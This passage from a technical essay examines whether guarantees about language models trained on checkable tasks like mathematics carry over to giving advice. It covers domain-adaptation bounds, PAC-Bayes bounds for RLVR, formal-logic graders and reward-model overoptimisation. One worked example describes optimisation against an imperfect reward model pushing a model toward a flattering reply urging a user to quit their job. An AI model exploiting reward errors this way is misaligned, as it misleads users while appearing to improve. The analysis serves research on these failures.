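The HΔH bound needs two things, and one is small divergence, which developers can act to reduce. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and uses that list to make its prediction. In domain-adversarial training, developers train a second network to predict from the representation which domain an input came from. They also train the first network to label source inputs correctly while producing representations that make the second network fail. If this works, the two domains' representations become indistinguishable, and the divergence between them falls to zero.

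*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains, so λ is zero.

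Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 1 and cannot be told apart. But the source label is now 1 in the upper half, while the target label is 1 in the lower half. The source and target errors of any classifier that uses this representation therefore add up to 100%, so reducing one raises the other. The HΔH bound still holds, but aligning the domains has made their labelling rules conflict, which raises λ from 0 to 1.

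Something similar happens whenever the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. Suppose 20% of the source answers are acceptable and 80% of the target answers are. If the representations match perfectly, a classifier must approve the same share of answers in both domains. Whatever that share is, its two errors add up to at least 60 points, so a source error of 5% implies a target error of at least 55%. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment. If the label frequencies differ at least as much as the representations do, then

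$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{representations})\big)^2$$

where d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target versions of each quantity, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound is rather loose. For perfect alignment with frequencies of 20% and 80%, it gives 14 points instead of 60. It also gives zero for the example with the shifted intervals, where the label frequencies are equal and the errors nevertheless add up to 100%. So matching the frequencies avoids this particular obstacle without making alignment safe.

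Zhao and colleagues then ran domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images that differed in how often some digits appeared. In the four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target digits rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source digits kept improving. The networks were small and the images low-resolution, and the curves fit the theory but don't prove that label frequencies caused the decline. A developer tracking only source accuracy and the similarity of the domains would have missed the decline.

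Language model developers don't usually train this way. But people sometimes hope that a model has a single internal standard for good answers, which it applies to both mathematics and advice. Similar representations of the two kinds of answer wouldn't prove this, because in the interval example the representations match perfectly but the labels are opposite.

### Reweighting needs overlap

A different approach leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each one counts. *Importance weighting* gives each source input x the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source. Under covariate shift, and if every target input can also occur in the source,

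$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \mathrm{E}_{x \sim D_S}\big[w(x)\cdot \mathrm{err}_h(x)\big]$$

where err_h(x) is the probability that h is wrong about x. This is an equation with no divergence and no λ in it.

Suppose the model that solved 820 of 1,000 problems got 720 of the 800 easy ones right and 100 of the 200 hard ones. To estimate its accuracy on an exam with 20% easy and 80% hard problems of the same kinds, we give each easy problem a weight of 0.2/0.8 = ¼ and each hard problem a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted count of correct answers is 720 × ¼ + 100 × 4 = 580 out of 1,000, so the estimated accuracy is 58%.

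Each problem now contributes up to 4 instead of up to 1, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality quadruples, from 4.3 points to about 17. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such estimates have a large variance and that the method doesn't apply where the source fails to cover the target. It calls this lack of coverage typical of the high-dimensional problems that machine learning now addresses.

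The equation also depends on the source and target labels agreeing where the domains overlap. In a variant of the earlier example, the target domain is still the top 1% of the line, but the source and target inputs coincide there. Ordinary training minimises the source error, so it picks the cut-off at 97% and predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting concentrates on the source inputs in the top 1%, which are labelled 1, so it predicts 1 for every target input. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels agree with the source labels, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are reversed. Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to show that a learner can't determine from its data whether reweighting will reduce or increase its target error.

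Some methods choose the weights to make the reweighted source as similar to the target as possible. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that this can increase λ by any amount, and that the increase cannot be detected without target labels.

For requests with no counterpart in the source, there is nothing to weight. Let u be the share of such requests in the target domain, and let e be the model's error on the rest. The model could be right about all the uncovered requests or wrong about all of them, so

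$$(1-u)\,e \;\le\; \varepsilon_T \;\le\; (1-u)\,e + u$$

If a share u = 80% of the target requests have no counterpart in the source tasks, and the error e on the rest is 5%, the target error is between 1% and 81%. Reducing e to zero only shifts the range to 0% to 80%. The width of the range is always u, so narrowing it to ten points requires source tasks that cover 90% of the target requests. If the source is competition mathematics and the target is requests for advice, u is 1 and the range is 0% to 100%.

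A looser definition of a counterpart reduces the calculated u, but each looser match adds an assumption about advice that nobody has tested. For example, the question about the mother involves working out how long the savings would last, and plenty of mathematics problems involve similar calculations. To count those problems as counterparts, someone has to show that the model is as reliable on the calculation inside the message as on the one in the archive, and that the calculation decides whether the whole reply is good.

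### Learners that may refuse

So far the learner has had to return a classifier whatever the data looked like. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let it refuse. Their learner sees labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and then either rejects the target domain or accepts it and returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

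1. *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε.
2. *Completeness*: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

This version assumes that some member of the class labels both domains perfectly. Without that assumption, the certificate weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid the dependence on λ.

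Their main method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates, such as the average of x₁²x₃. This avoids computing the HΔH-divergence, which is intractable. The learner rejects if the moments of the target sample, up to some degree, differ from those of the source. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source must therefore nearly agree on the target. As a result, the method works for classes whose members each lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together.

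*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends this to neural networks that output a number. Its certificate limits the target error, measured as a root-mean-square difference, to the lowest source error that any network in the class can reach, plus λ, plus ε. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the target inputs, but it does require a mild limit on the size of the labels and some conditions on the source inputs. For networks with one hidden layer of a standard type and suitably bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For more general networks, it grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer, and language models have thousands of neurons in each layer.

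Besides scale, a certificate for advice faces the obstacle that the learner may have to refuse most of the time. Completeness doesn't require the learner to accept unless the two input distributions are identical, so a learner that refused every move from mathematics to another domain would satisfy the definition. If the class of classifiers is rich and δ is small, the learner must usually refuse. Suppose the class contains two classifiers that agree on all the mathematics and disagree on all the advice. The data look the same whichever of them is correct, so the learner accepts with the same probability in both cases. Whenever it accepts, its classifier is wrong about at least half of the advice in at least one case. Soundness limits the probability of accepting such a classifier to δ in each case, so the learner can accept with probability at most 2δ. If δ is 5%, it must refuse at least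 90% of the time.

A learner that refuses a whole domain also refuses any familiar requests in it. In a related framework, PQ learning, the learner refuses individual inputs instead. It may refuse at most a share ε of source inputs, and the probability that it answers a target input wrongly must be at most ε. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the source distribution can be anything, an efficient learner of either kind can be turned into an efficient learner of the other. It also shows that, unless a long-studied learning problem turns out to be easy, neither kind can be efficient without assumptions about the source inputs, even for linear classifiers. If 20% of the requests were mathematics and 80% were requests for advice, a PQ learner could satisfy its guarantee by answering the mathematics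 and declining all the requests for advice.

Stavropoulos offers the latest refinement. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of a classifier h is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f \in H}\big[\varepsilon_T(h,f) - \varepsilon_S(f)\big]$$

SMAE(h) is small if h agrees, on target inputs, with every classifier that does well on the source. Computing it requires only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The target error of h satisfies ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ. To prove this, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with h* on target inputs plus the target error of h*. By definition, that disagreement is at most SMAE(h) plus the source error of h*, and the source and target errors of h* add up to λ.

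This improves on the earlier certificates, which add the lowest achievable source error to λ. If the domains are identical and the best classifier errs on 5% of inputs, λ is 10%, and the certificate falls from 15% to 10%, ignoring ε. The improvement does not help when the source is mathematics and the target is advice. A rich class contains a classifier that gets all the mathematics right and disagrees with h on all the advice, so SMAE(h) is 1 and the bound is 100% plus λ.

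### Can many training tasks stand in for a new one?

Developers train models on code, logic puzzles, science questions and instructions with testable constraints as well as competition mathematics, and one might expect a model that has mastered hundreds of different tasks to handle one more. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) provides a theory of this. In its model, a learner faces an *environment* of related tasks. The learner samples several tasks, and several examples of each, and looks for a hypothesis space (a restricted class of possible solutions) that contains good solutions to all of them. Baxter proves, under certain restrictions, that a space that works for enough sampled tasks will also work for new tasks from the same environment.

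In handwriting recognition, for example, recognising each character in each script is a separate task. A way of processing images that helps with many characters will probably help with one the learner has never seen, so the learner can search a much smaller space when learning to recognise it.

Two features of the theorem limit its use for advice. The first is that it guarantees only that a new task will be easier to *learn*. Learning the task still takes labelled examples of it, which we lack for advice. For instance, a good hypothesis space for characters reduces the number of labelled examples needed to learn a new letter, but not to zero.

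The other limit is that the training tasks and the new tasks must come from a common pool. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) assumes that tasks come from an underlying probability distribution, and its guarantee covers new tasks from that distribution. Developers choose tasks for RLVR because a program can check them, so the chance of drawing a request for advice from their pool is zero. We would learn more about that pool from a thousand more checkable tasks, but the theorem would still guarantee nothing about tasks outside it.

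Transfer may not require random sampling. It may be enough that the training tasks together exercise every skill the new task requires, which might also explain why transfer happens when it does. To apply this to advice, we would have to list the skills that good advice requires and show that checkable tasks exercise all of them. Checkable tasks can exercise arithmetic and careful reading, but it is much less clear which of them would train a model to notice that a user has already decided and is looking for permission.

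A similar problem arises in evaluating decisions. Suppose a judge releases 60% of defendants before trial, and 10% of those released fail to return to court. Nobody observes what the other 40% would have done. If the judge had released everyone, anywhere from 6% to 46% could have failed to return, by the same arithmetic as for requests without a counterpart. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the *selective labels* problem, in which the data available for evaluating a new system come from decisions made under the old one. The judge presumably detained the people who seemed least likely to return, so the 10% rate probably does not hold for them.

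Checkability selects tasks in much the same way. The tasks with labels are the ones with short, definite answers, and there is no reason to think that a model's accuracy on those is typical of its accuracy elsewhere. Courts have an advantage here because judges differ in how lenient they are. A defendant whom one judge detains may closely resemble a defendant whom another releases, so researchers can learn something about detained defendants from similar ones who were released. Differences in leniency between answer keys don't help in the same way, because no answer key covers questions such as whether someone should leave work to care for a parent.

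### Which assumptions could a developer check?

The table lists the assumptions behind these guarantees. The argument from two rules leaves open the assumption in the last row, which concerns the training method more than the domains.

| Assumption | Can a developer check it without target labels? | Is it plausible for advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: an input found in both domains has the same label in both | No, except that it holds automatically if the domains share no inputs | Yes, but only because mathematics and advice share no requests, so it says nothing |
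| Small divergence between the inputs | Partly: one good domain classifier proves that it is large, but proving that it is small is computationally hard | No |
| Small λ: one model in the class does well in both domains | No | Perhaps, but it doesn't identify that model |
| Matching representations inside the model | Yes | Training could produce them, but the labels might still fail to line up |
| Overlap: every target request has a counterpart in the source | Largely, by comparing requests, though someone must decide what counts as a counterpart | No |
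| The target inputs pass a testable learner's check | Yes | No, a sound learner with a rich class almost always refuses |
| Training tasks and advice come from one pool | Yes, by looking at how developers chose the tasks | No, they chose tasks that a program can check |
| Among the rules that fit the source, training picks the intended one | No, although experiments on other domains give some evidence | Unknown |

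## Bounds for language models and for the reward models that train them

The theorems so far give every model in a class the same margin of error. PAC-Bayes bounds give each model its own margin, which is narrow when the change that training made has a short description. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for models with billions of weights trained by RLVR. Their main bounds cover new problems from the model's training domain.

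### Why a short description helps

When a model is scored on its own training problems, the developer has not fixed the model in advance, because training used those problems to set its weights. For the 20 saved copies in the first section, the remedy was to divide the 5% risk of an unlucky sample equally among them. But training chooses among so many possible weight changes that equal shares of the risk would make the margin too wide to be useful.

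The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose we write each possible weight change as a string of bits, in a code that we fix before seeing the problems, and give a change that takes C bits a share 2^−C of the risk. If no description in the code is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1, so the total risk stays within δ. For m training problems, the margin for a change of C bits is then

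$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Each extra bit halves a change's share of the risk and adds about 0.69 to the numerator. With 456,285 problems, the margin is 2.8 points for a 1,000-bit change and 87 points for a million-bit change. The formula holds for all changes at once, so it applies however the developer found the one they use.

### When the answers are random

A language model can give different answers to the same problem because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random. At each step it assigns a score to every possible next token, and the probabilities depend on these scores. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for language models covered the first phase of training, where the loss on a given text is a fixed number, so this randomness didn't arise.

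Zhu and colleagues handle the randomness of sampling with the Gumbel-max trick. They add a random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. Each token has the same probability of being picked as in ordinary sampling. But the random numbers don't depend on the model, so we can treat them as drawn in advance, along with the problems. For a given problem and its random numbers, each weight change then produces one definite answer, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again.

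With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's true accuracy is then no lower than its measured accuracy minus the penalty

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}} + \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here n is the number of answers per problem. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of m₀ of the m training problems, because running the model on all of them would take a lot of compute. The first square root accounts for the resulting sampling error. The term 2 ln C covers the extra bits that mark where a description ends.

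### Fitting the training into a kilobyte

Ordinary training changes far too many numbers for this formula to be of any use. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a compressed model in three stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights:

1. *Teacher*. They trained the model with RLVR using LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a much smaller set of adjustments.
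2. *Distillation*. A student with the same original weights wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. The student could adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all.
3. *Quantization*. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five values and compressed the resulting list.

The original weights and the rules for turning the 3,984 numbers into weight changes are the same for every student, so they don't count towards C. In mathematics, the compressed list came to 7,642 bits. Another 84 bits specify the number of levels (five) and their values, for a total of 7,726 bits, or less than a kilobyte.

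The penalty for mathematics is 10.9 points, given 456,285 training problems, a sample of 4,096, 64 answers to each and a δ of 0.05. The first square root contributes 2.24 points and the rest 8.64. A student with a measured accuracy of 60% would therefore be guaranteed to get at least 49.1% of new problems from the same source right. The students' descriptions were on average 14,796 times shorter than their teachers'. A description longer than the student's 7,726 bits by that factor would raise the penalty to more than 1,000 points.

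The same formula gives 8.3 points for general-knowledge questions, 7.7 for programming and 6.0 for translating requests into database queries (text-to-SQL), which had 2.5 million training examples. These values match the range of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. The students' guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the original model's scores, so the training must have taught them something that works on new problems of the same kind. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, but the guarantee doesn't cover the teachers, which developers would prefer to release.

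Each training run had 200 steps with 64 problems per step, so it used at most 12,800 of the mathematics problems. Testing on 4,096 of the unused ones would have given a margin of 2.4 points, which is narrower than the compression bound's. The compression bound is more interesting as an explanation, because a student that differs from the original model by 7,726 bits has less than one bit for each problem it trained on and so can't have done well by memorising the answers.

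The proof assumes the original model hadn't already learned from the same problems. The mathematics set comes from a public 2024 collection, and Qwen3.5-4B came out in 2026. If its developers trained it on that collection, the problems are not independent of the starting weights and the proof doesn't apply.

### In another domain, a fresh test

Zhu and colleagues also state a theorem for a different target domain. For m′ labelled target problems and n′ answers to each, with probability at least 1 − δ,

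$$\text{target accuracy} \ge \text{measured target accuracy} - \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

With 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and a δ of 0.05, the margin is about 2.4 points. It is narrower than the margin for the training domain because the model was final before anyone drew the target problems, so the margin no longer depends on the number of bits.

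The source domain doesn't appear in the formula. The theorem assumes what Zhu and colleagues call a "labeled OOD oracle" (OOD stands for out of distribution), a checker that can judge any answer to any target problem. With such a checker, the method is an ordinary test in the target domain, and it would give the same margin for a model that had never trained on mathematics. Without the checker, there is no measured target accuracy and so no bound. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their main bounds: "They fail to hold under domain shift without labeled out-of-domain data."

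The tests do provide evidence of transfer. Zhu and colleagues tested each of the four students in the three domains where it hadn't trained, giving twelve source–target pairs. In nine of these, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's measured accuracy. The best result came from the mathematics student on general knowledge, where the guarantee was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. The worst came from the text-to-SQL student on mathematics, where the guarantee was 4.0 points below. The margin accounts for about 2.4 of those points, so the student's measured accuracy was only about 1.6 points below the original model's.

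Zhu and colleagues suggest that mathematics training produces broadly transferable representations, but part of the best result may have a simpler explanation. The general-knowledge checker accepts only answers in a particular kind of box, which the mathematics checker also looks for, and answers in every domain had to fit within 4,096 tokens. A model that had learned from mathematics to finish in time and box its answer would score higher on general knowledge without knowing more or reasoning better. Those habits would still count as transfer, but they would not help someone asking about a sick parent.

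### Graders trained on formal logic

What advice lacks is a checker. Perhaps developers could train one where labels are cheap and accurate, and then use it in other domains.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this, called FoVer, in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They trained *process reward models*, which grade each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. They labeled the training steps using two programs that check formal reasoning, the logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle. Suppose the premises are that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true, and the first step of a solution is to infer B from A and "A implies B". The solver searches for a case in which both of those statements are true and B is false, and finds none, so the step is correct. If the next step is to infer C from B and "A implies B",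 the solver finds a counterexample, because the step should have used "B implies C".

Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 such steps, half of them wrong, and trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to label each step correct or incorrect. They then tested these graders on reasoning in ordinary language. One test used mathematics solutions whose steps people had labelled, and measured the probability that a grader scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one, which is 50% for guessing. Training raised this probability from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

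In the other test, a language model wrote seven solutions to each problem and the grader picked one. A solution's score was the lowest score among its steps. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the chosen solution had the right answer, before and after the grader's training.

| Problems | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic in ordinary language | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
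| Mathematics in ordinary language | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Academic subjects other than mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Puzzles about schedules, moving objects and sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

The last three rows cover tasks unlike those in training. Llama improved significantly on two of them and did worse on the third, while none of Qwen's changes was statistically significant. Yet both graders had improved by 9.9 points at spotting errors in mathematics, so that improvement poorly predicted how much each would help on other tasks.

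Kamoi and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other Qwen-based graders, which other researchers had trained on mathematics and, in one case, also on programming. All three did a little better than untrained Qwen on the academic subjects, but a little worse on the sentence task and the puzzles. Most of these tests used samples of 250 problems, so small differences may be due to chance.

The trained grader can catch errors in a new domain, but it can also penalize harmless steps. In one puzzle, Lisa saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm, and a solution concluded that Sarah could have been at an art show during those hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, untrained Llama gave this step 0.94 and the trained grader gave it 0.06. But in a mathematics solution, the score for a harmless step, which rounded 5.444… to 5.44 on the way to finding a whole number, fell from 1.00 to 0.68. Formal proofs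 don't allow rounding, so the grader seems to have learned a stricter labelling rule than the new domain requires. A grader like this might also mark down a reply to the question about the mother for estimating that the savings would last "about six months".

All of these benchmarks have answer keys, so Kamoi and colleagues could check whether the graders helped. The benchmarks don't test whether a grader trained on formal proofs can recognise good advice.

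### A bound for transferred graders

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, offer a theorem to explain FoVer's results. Their bound on a grader's error in a new domain adds several terms:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{training error} + \Delta + D(1 + 2L) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(4\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}} + 2R$$

Δ is the share of training labels that the formal tools get wrong, and KL has the same role as the number of bits above. R measures how flexible the class of graders is, and L measures how sharply a grader's score can change between similar steps. D is the total-variation distance between the reasoning steps in the two domains (TV in the second section).

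The problem is the distance D, which is close to 1 because a step in formal notation, such as ((A → B) ∧ A) → B, practically never occurs in an English solution to a scheduling puzzle, and English sentences don't occur in the formal proofs. The bound on the error is therefore close to or above 100% even if every other term is zero. Rahman and Alsharari report results for distances between 0.05 and 0.30, which would mean that most formal steps had an exact counterpart in the new domain.

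Even those results don't follow from the theorem. No term in the bound is negative, so the bound can't be smaller than the distance D. But the paper lists a bound of 0.252 for a distance of 0.30.

The theorem also has no term for differences between the labelling rules, whereas Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues has a separate one. Such differences occur in practice, as with the grader that objected to rounding.

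Rahman and Alsharari also calculate how many training examples would keep the target error within ε of the training error. The number in their theorem is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\big(\varepsilon - \Delta - D(1 + 2L)\big)^2}$$

and the result applies only if ε is larger than the terms subtracted from it. Take Δ and L to be zero and ε to be 0.20. Moving from a distance of 0.05 to one of 0.15 then multiplies the required number of examples by nine, and at 0.20 no number is enough. For dissimilar text, ε would have to be about 1 or more, which allows the grader to be wrong every time. The paper's abstract gives a simpler formula that leaves out the distance altogether. Taken at face value, it promises that enough formal proofs would produce an accurate grader for any domain whatever.

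So FoVer's improvements on some unfamiliar tasks are observed transfer, and VeriBound neither guarantees them nor explains why Llama gained more than Qwen.

### How optimization moves the answers

Even if a reward model transfers, and a developer can confirm that it judges advice accurately on average, the language model trained with it may still give bad advice. Developers measure a reward model's error on answers that the current language model tends to write. They then use the reward model to change which answers the language model writes, and the reward model's error on the new answers may be much larger.

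The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-N*, in which the language model writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that the true quality of ordinary replies to the question about the mother is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and that the reward model scores them all correctly. Suppose also that one reply in 1,000 flatters the user and urges them to quit tomorrow. Its true quality is 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1.

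On average this reward model looks excellent. Its mean error is 0.001, and if we show it random pairs of replies, it picks the better one 99.8% of the time. But a single piece of flattery among the N replies always wins:

| Replies to choose from (N) | Chance that flattery wins | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
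| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The average reward keeps rising while true quality rises and then collapses. A developer who sees only the rewards would conclude that 5,000 replies are better than 100.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this in general. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers, which is 0.001 in the example. Choosing among N answers can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before. Call this multiplier w. Its average over the original answers is 1, so the average of w² is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

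$$\text{average error after selection} = \mathrm{E}\big[w \cdot |\text{error}|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathrm{E}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon^2} \le \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example this limit is 0.1 for ten replies, which is a useful guarantee, but 1 for 1,000 replies, which is vacuous. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss of quality grows at about this rate, so a better proof couldn't remove the problem. The multiplier is the importance weight from the previous section, except that here the requests stay the same and the optimization creates the difference between source and target.

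Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-N on primary-school mathematics problems, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. With 8,192 answers to choose from, the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, and the best one raised it by 13.1%. They could tell which reward models helped and which hurt because the problems have an answer key.

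An earlier paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explains geometrically why the true reward can rise before it falls. In the simple decision problems it studies, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and training moves in the direction that raises the imperfect reward fastest. At first this may raise the true reward too. When the path meets a face of the solid, it has to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

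In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the original model plays a similar role to N. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies training that maximizes the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If this training reaches its optimum, it multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/λ), so the harm from an error in the reward grows exponentially as λ shrinks. In the example above, flattery would make up about 2% of replies with λ = 0.1, 12% with λ = 0.05 and 87% with λ = 0.02.

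Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed penalty and bounded rewards, the loss of true quality is at most a constant times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. A developer who made that error small enough would have a guarantee. But the constant depends on the penalty, and the error has to be small on requests for advice, so measuring it requires the missing target labels.

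Researchers disagree about how to measure quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a numerical "true reward" makes little sense when people only compare pairs of answers. They instead use the win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer beats a random answer from the original model. By that measure, best-of-N with the right N does as well as any method could with the same information. It still fails when N is too large, so the developer has to know where to stop. In the example, the best N lies between 10 and 100, but the developer cannot work this out from the rewards.

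Huang and colleagues, and Sriraman and Block, each propose selection methods that are less likely to pick answers the original model would rarely write, and prove that generating more answers can't lower quality below a guaranteed level. With the weakest reward model on the school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues' method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error.

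Averaging several reward models also helps if their errors are independent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of models. They leave systematic errors for future work, but these may be the main concern with advice. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer flattery, every reward model trained on their choices will probably share that error, and averaging won't remove it.

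Another approach is to collect new labels as the model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training, with the reward model updated between rounds. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the overoptimisation never disappeared. The simulations relied on a gold-standard reward model to define true quality, and no such model exists for advice.

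## Estimating performance in a new domain without labelled answers

A developer who can't get a guarantee about advice may settle for an estimate. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published several methods for estimating performance from labelled source problems and unlabelled target questions. They mostly tested these methods on image classifiers, using new or altered pictures but the same labelling rule. For example, a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" after someone adds artificial fog to it.

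### Counting confident answers

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. Average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence only to sort the answers. Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), has three steps:

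1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source problems.
2. Find the confidence cut-off for which the share of source answers above it equals that accuracy.
3. Run the model on unlabelled target questions. The share of answers above the same cut-off is the estimated accuracy.

For the model that solved 820 of 1,000 mathematics problems, the cut-off separates the 820 answers with the highest confidence from the other 180, say at 0.64. If 700 of its answers to 1,000 new questions have a confidence above 0.64, its estimated accuracy on them is 70%.

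The 820 answers above the cut-off needn't be the 820 correct ones. Perhaps 60 of them are wrong, and 60 of the answers below the cut-off are right. These exceptions cancel out in the source domain, but they may not in the target domain, where

$$\text{estimated accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{above and wrong}) - P(\text{below and right})$$

If 150 of the 700 confident answers are wrong and 50 of the other 300 are right, the true accuracy is 60% and the estimate is ten percentage points too high.

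In practice the estimates were often close. Garg and colleagues tested a version of ATC that measures confidence by how concentrated the probabilities are, and found average errors of 0.8 to 4.9 points on standard image collections. On text, the average error was 1.6 points for product reviews and 7.1 points for online comments. The method did worse when the target contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, such as new kinds of animal within a known group, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points.

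### A line through many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked at many models together. They trained them on the same source data, tested each one in both domains, and plotted target accuracy against source accuracy. They also stretched both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. On that scale, the models often lay close to a straight line:

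$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as the source and CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made in the same way, as the target. Across 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the stretched target scores, and for satellite images from later years it accounted for 98.4%. Both relationships are much more precise than one would expect from the HΔH bound.

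Fitting the line requires target labels, though, and some datasets have no such line. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

### Agreement in place of labels

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted the line without target labels. They measured how often two models give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. For neural networks, they found that when accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of models usually lie on nearly the same line. So a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

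For CIFAR-10.1, the line fitted to true accuracies has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. On that line, a model with a source accuracy of 82% would have a target accuracy of 71.0%. The agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, which gives 71.9%. The match is worse for CIFAR-10.2, another newer collection, where the two lines give 66.1% and 70.6%.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the model being evaluated agrees with each of the other models on the target data. The table gives the average errors of ALine-D and ATC in the same experiments, in percentage points.

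| Target data | Do accuracies lie on a line? | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Yes | 1.11 | 1.21 |
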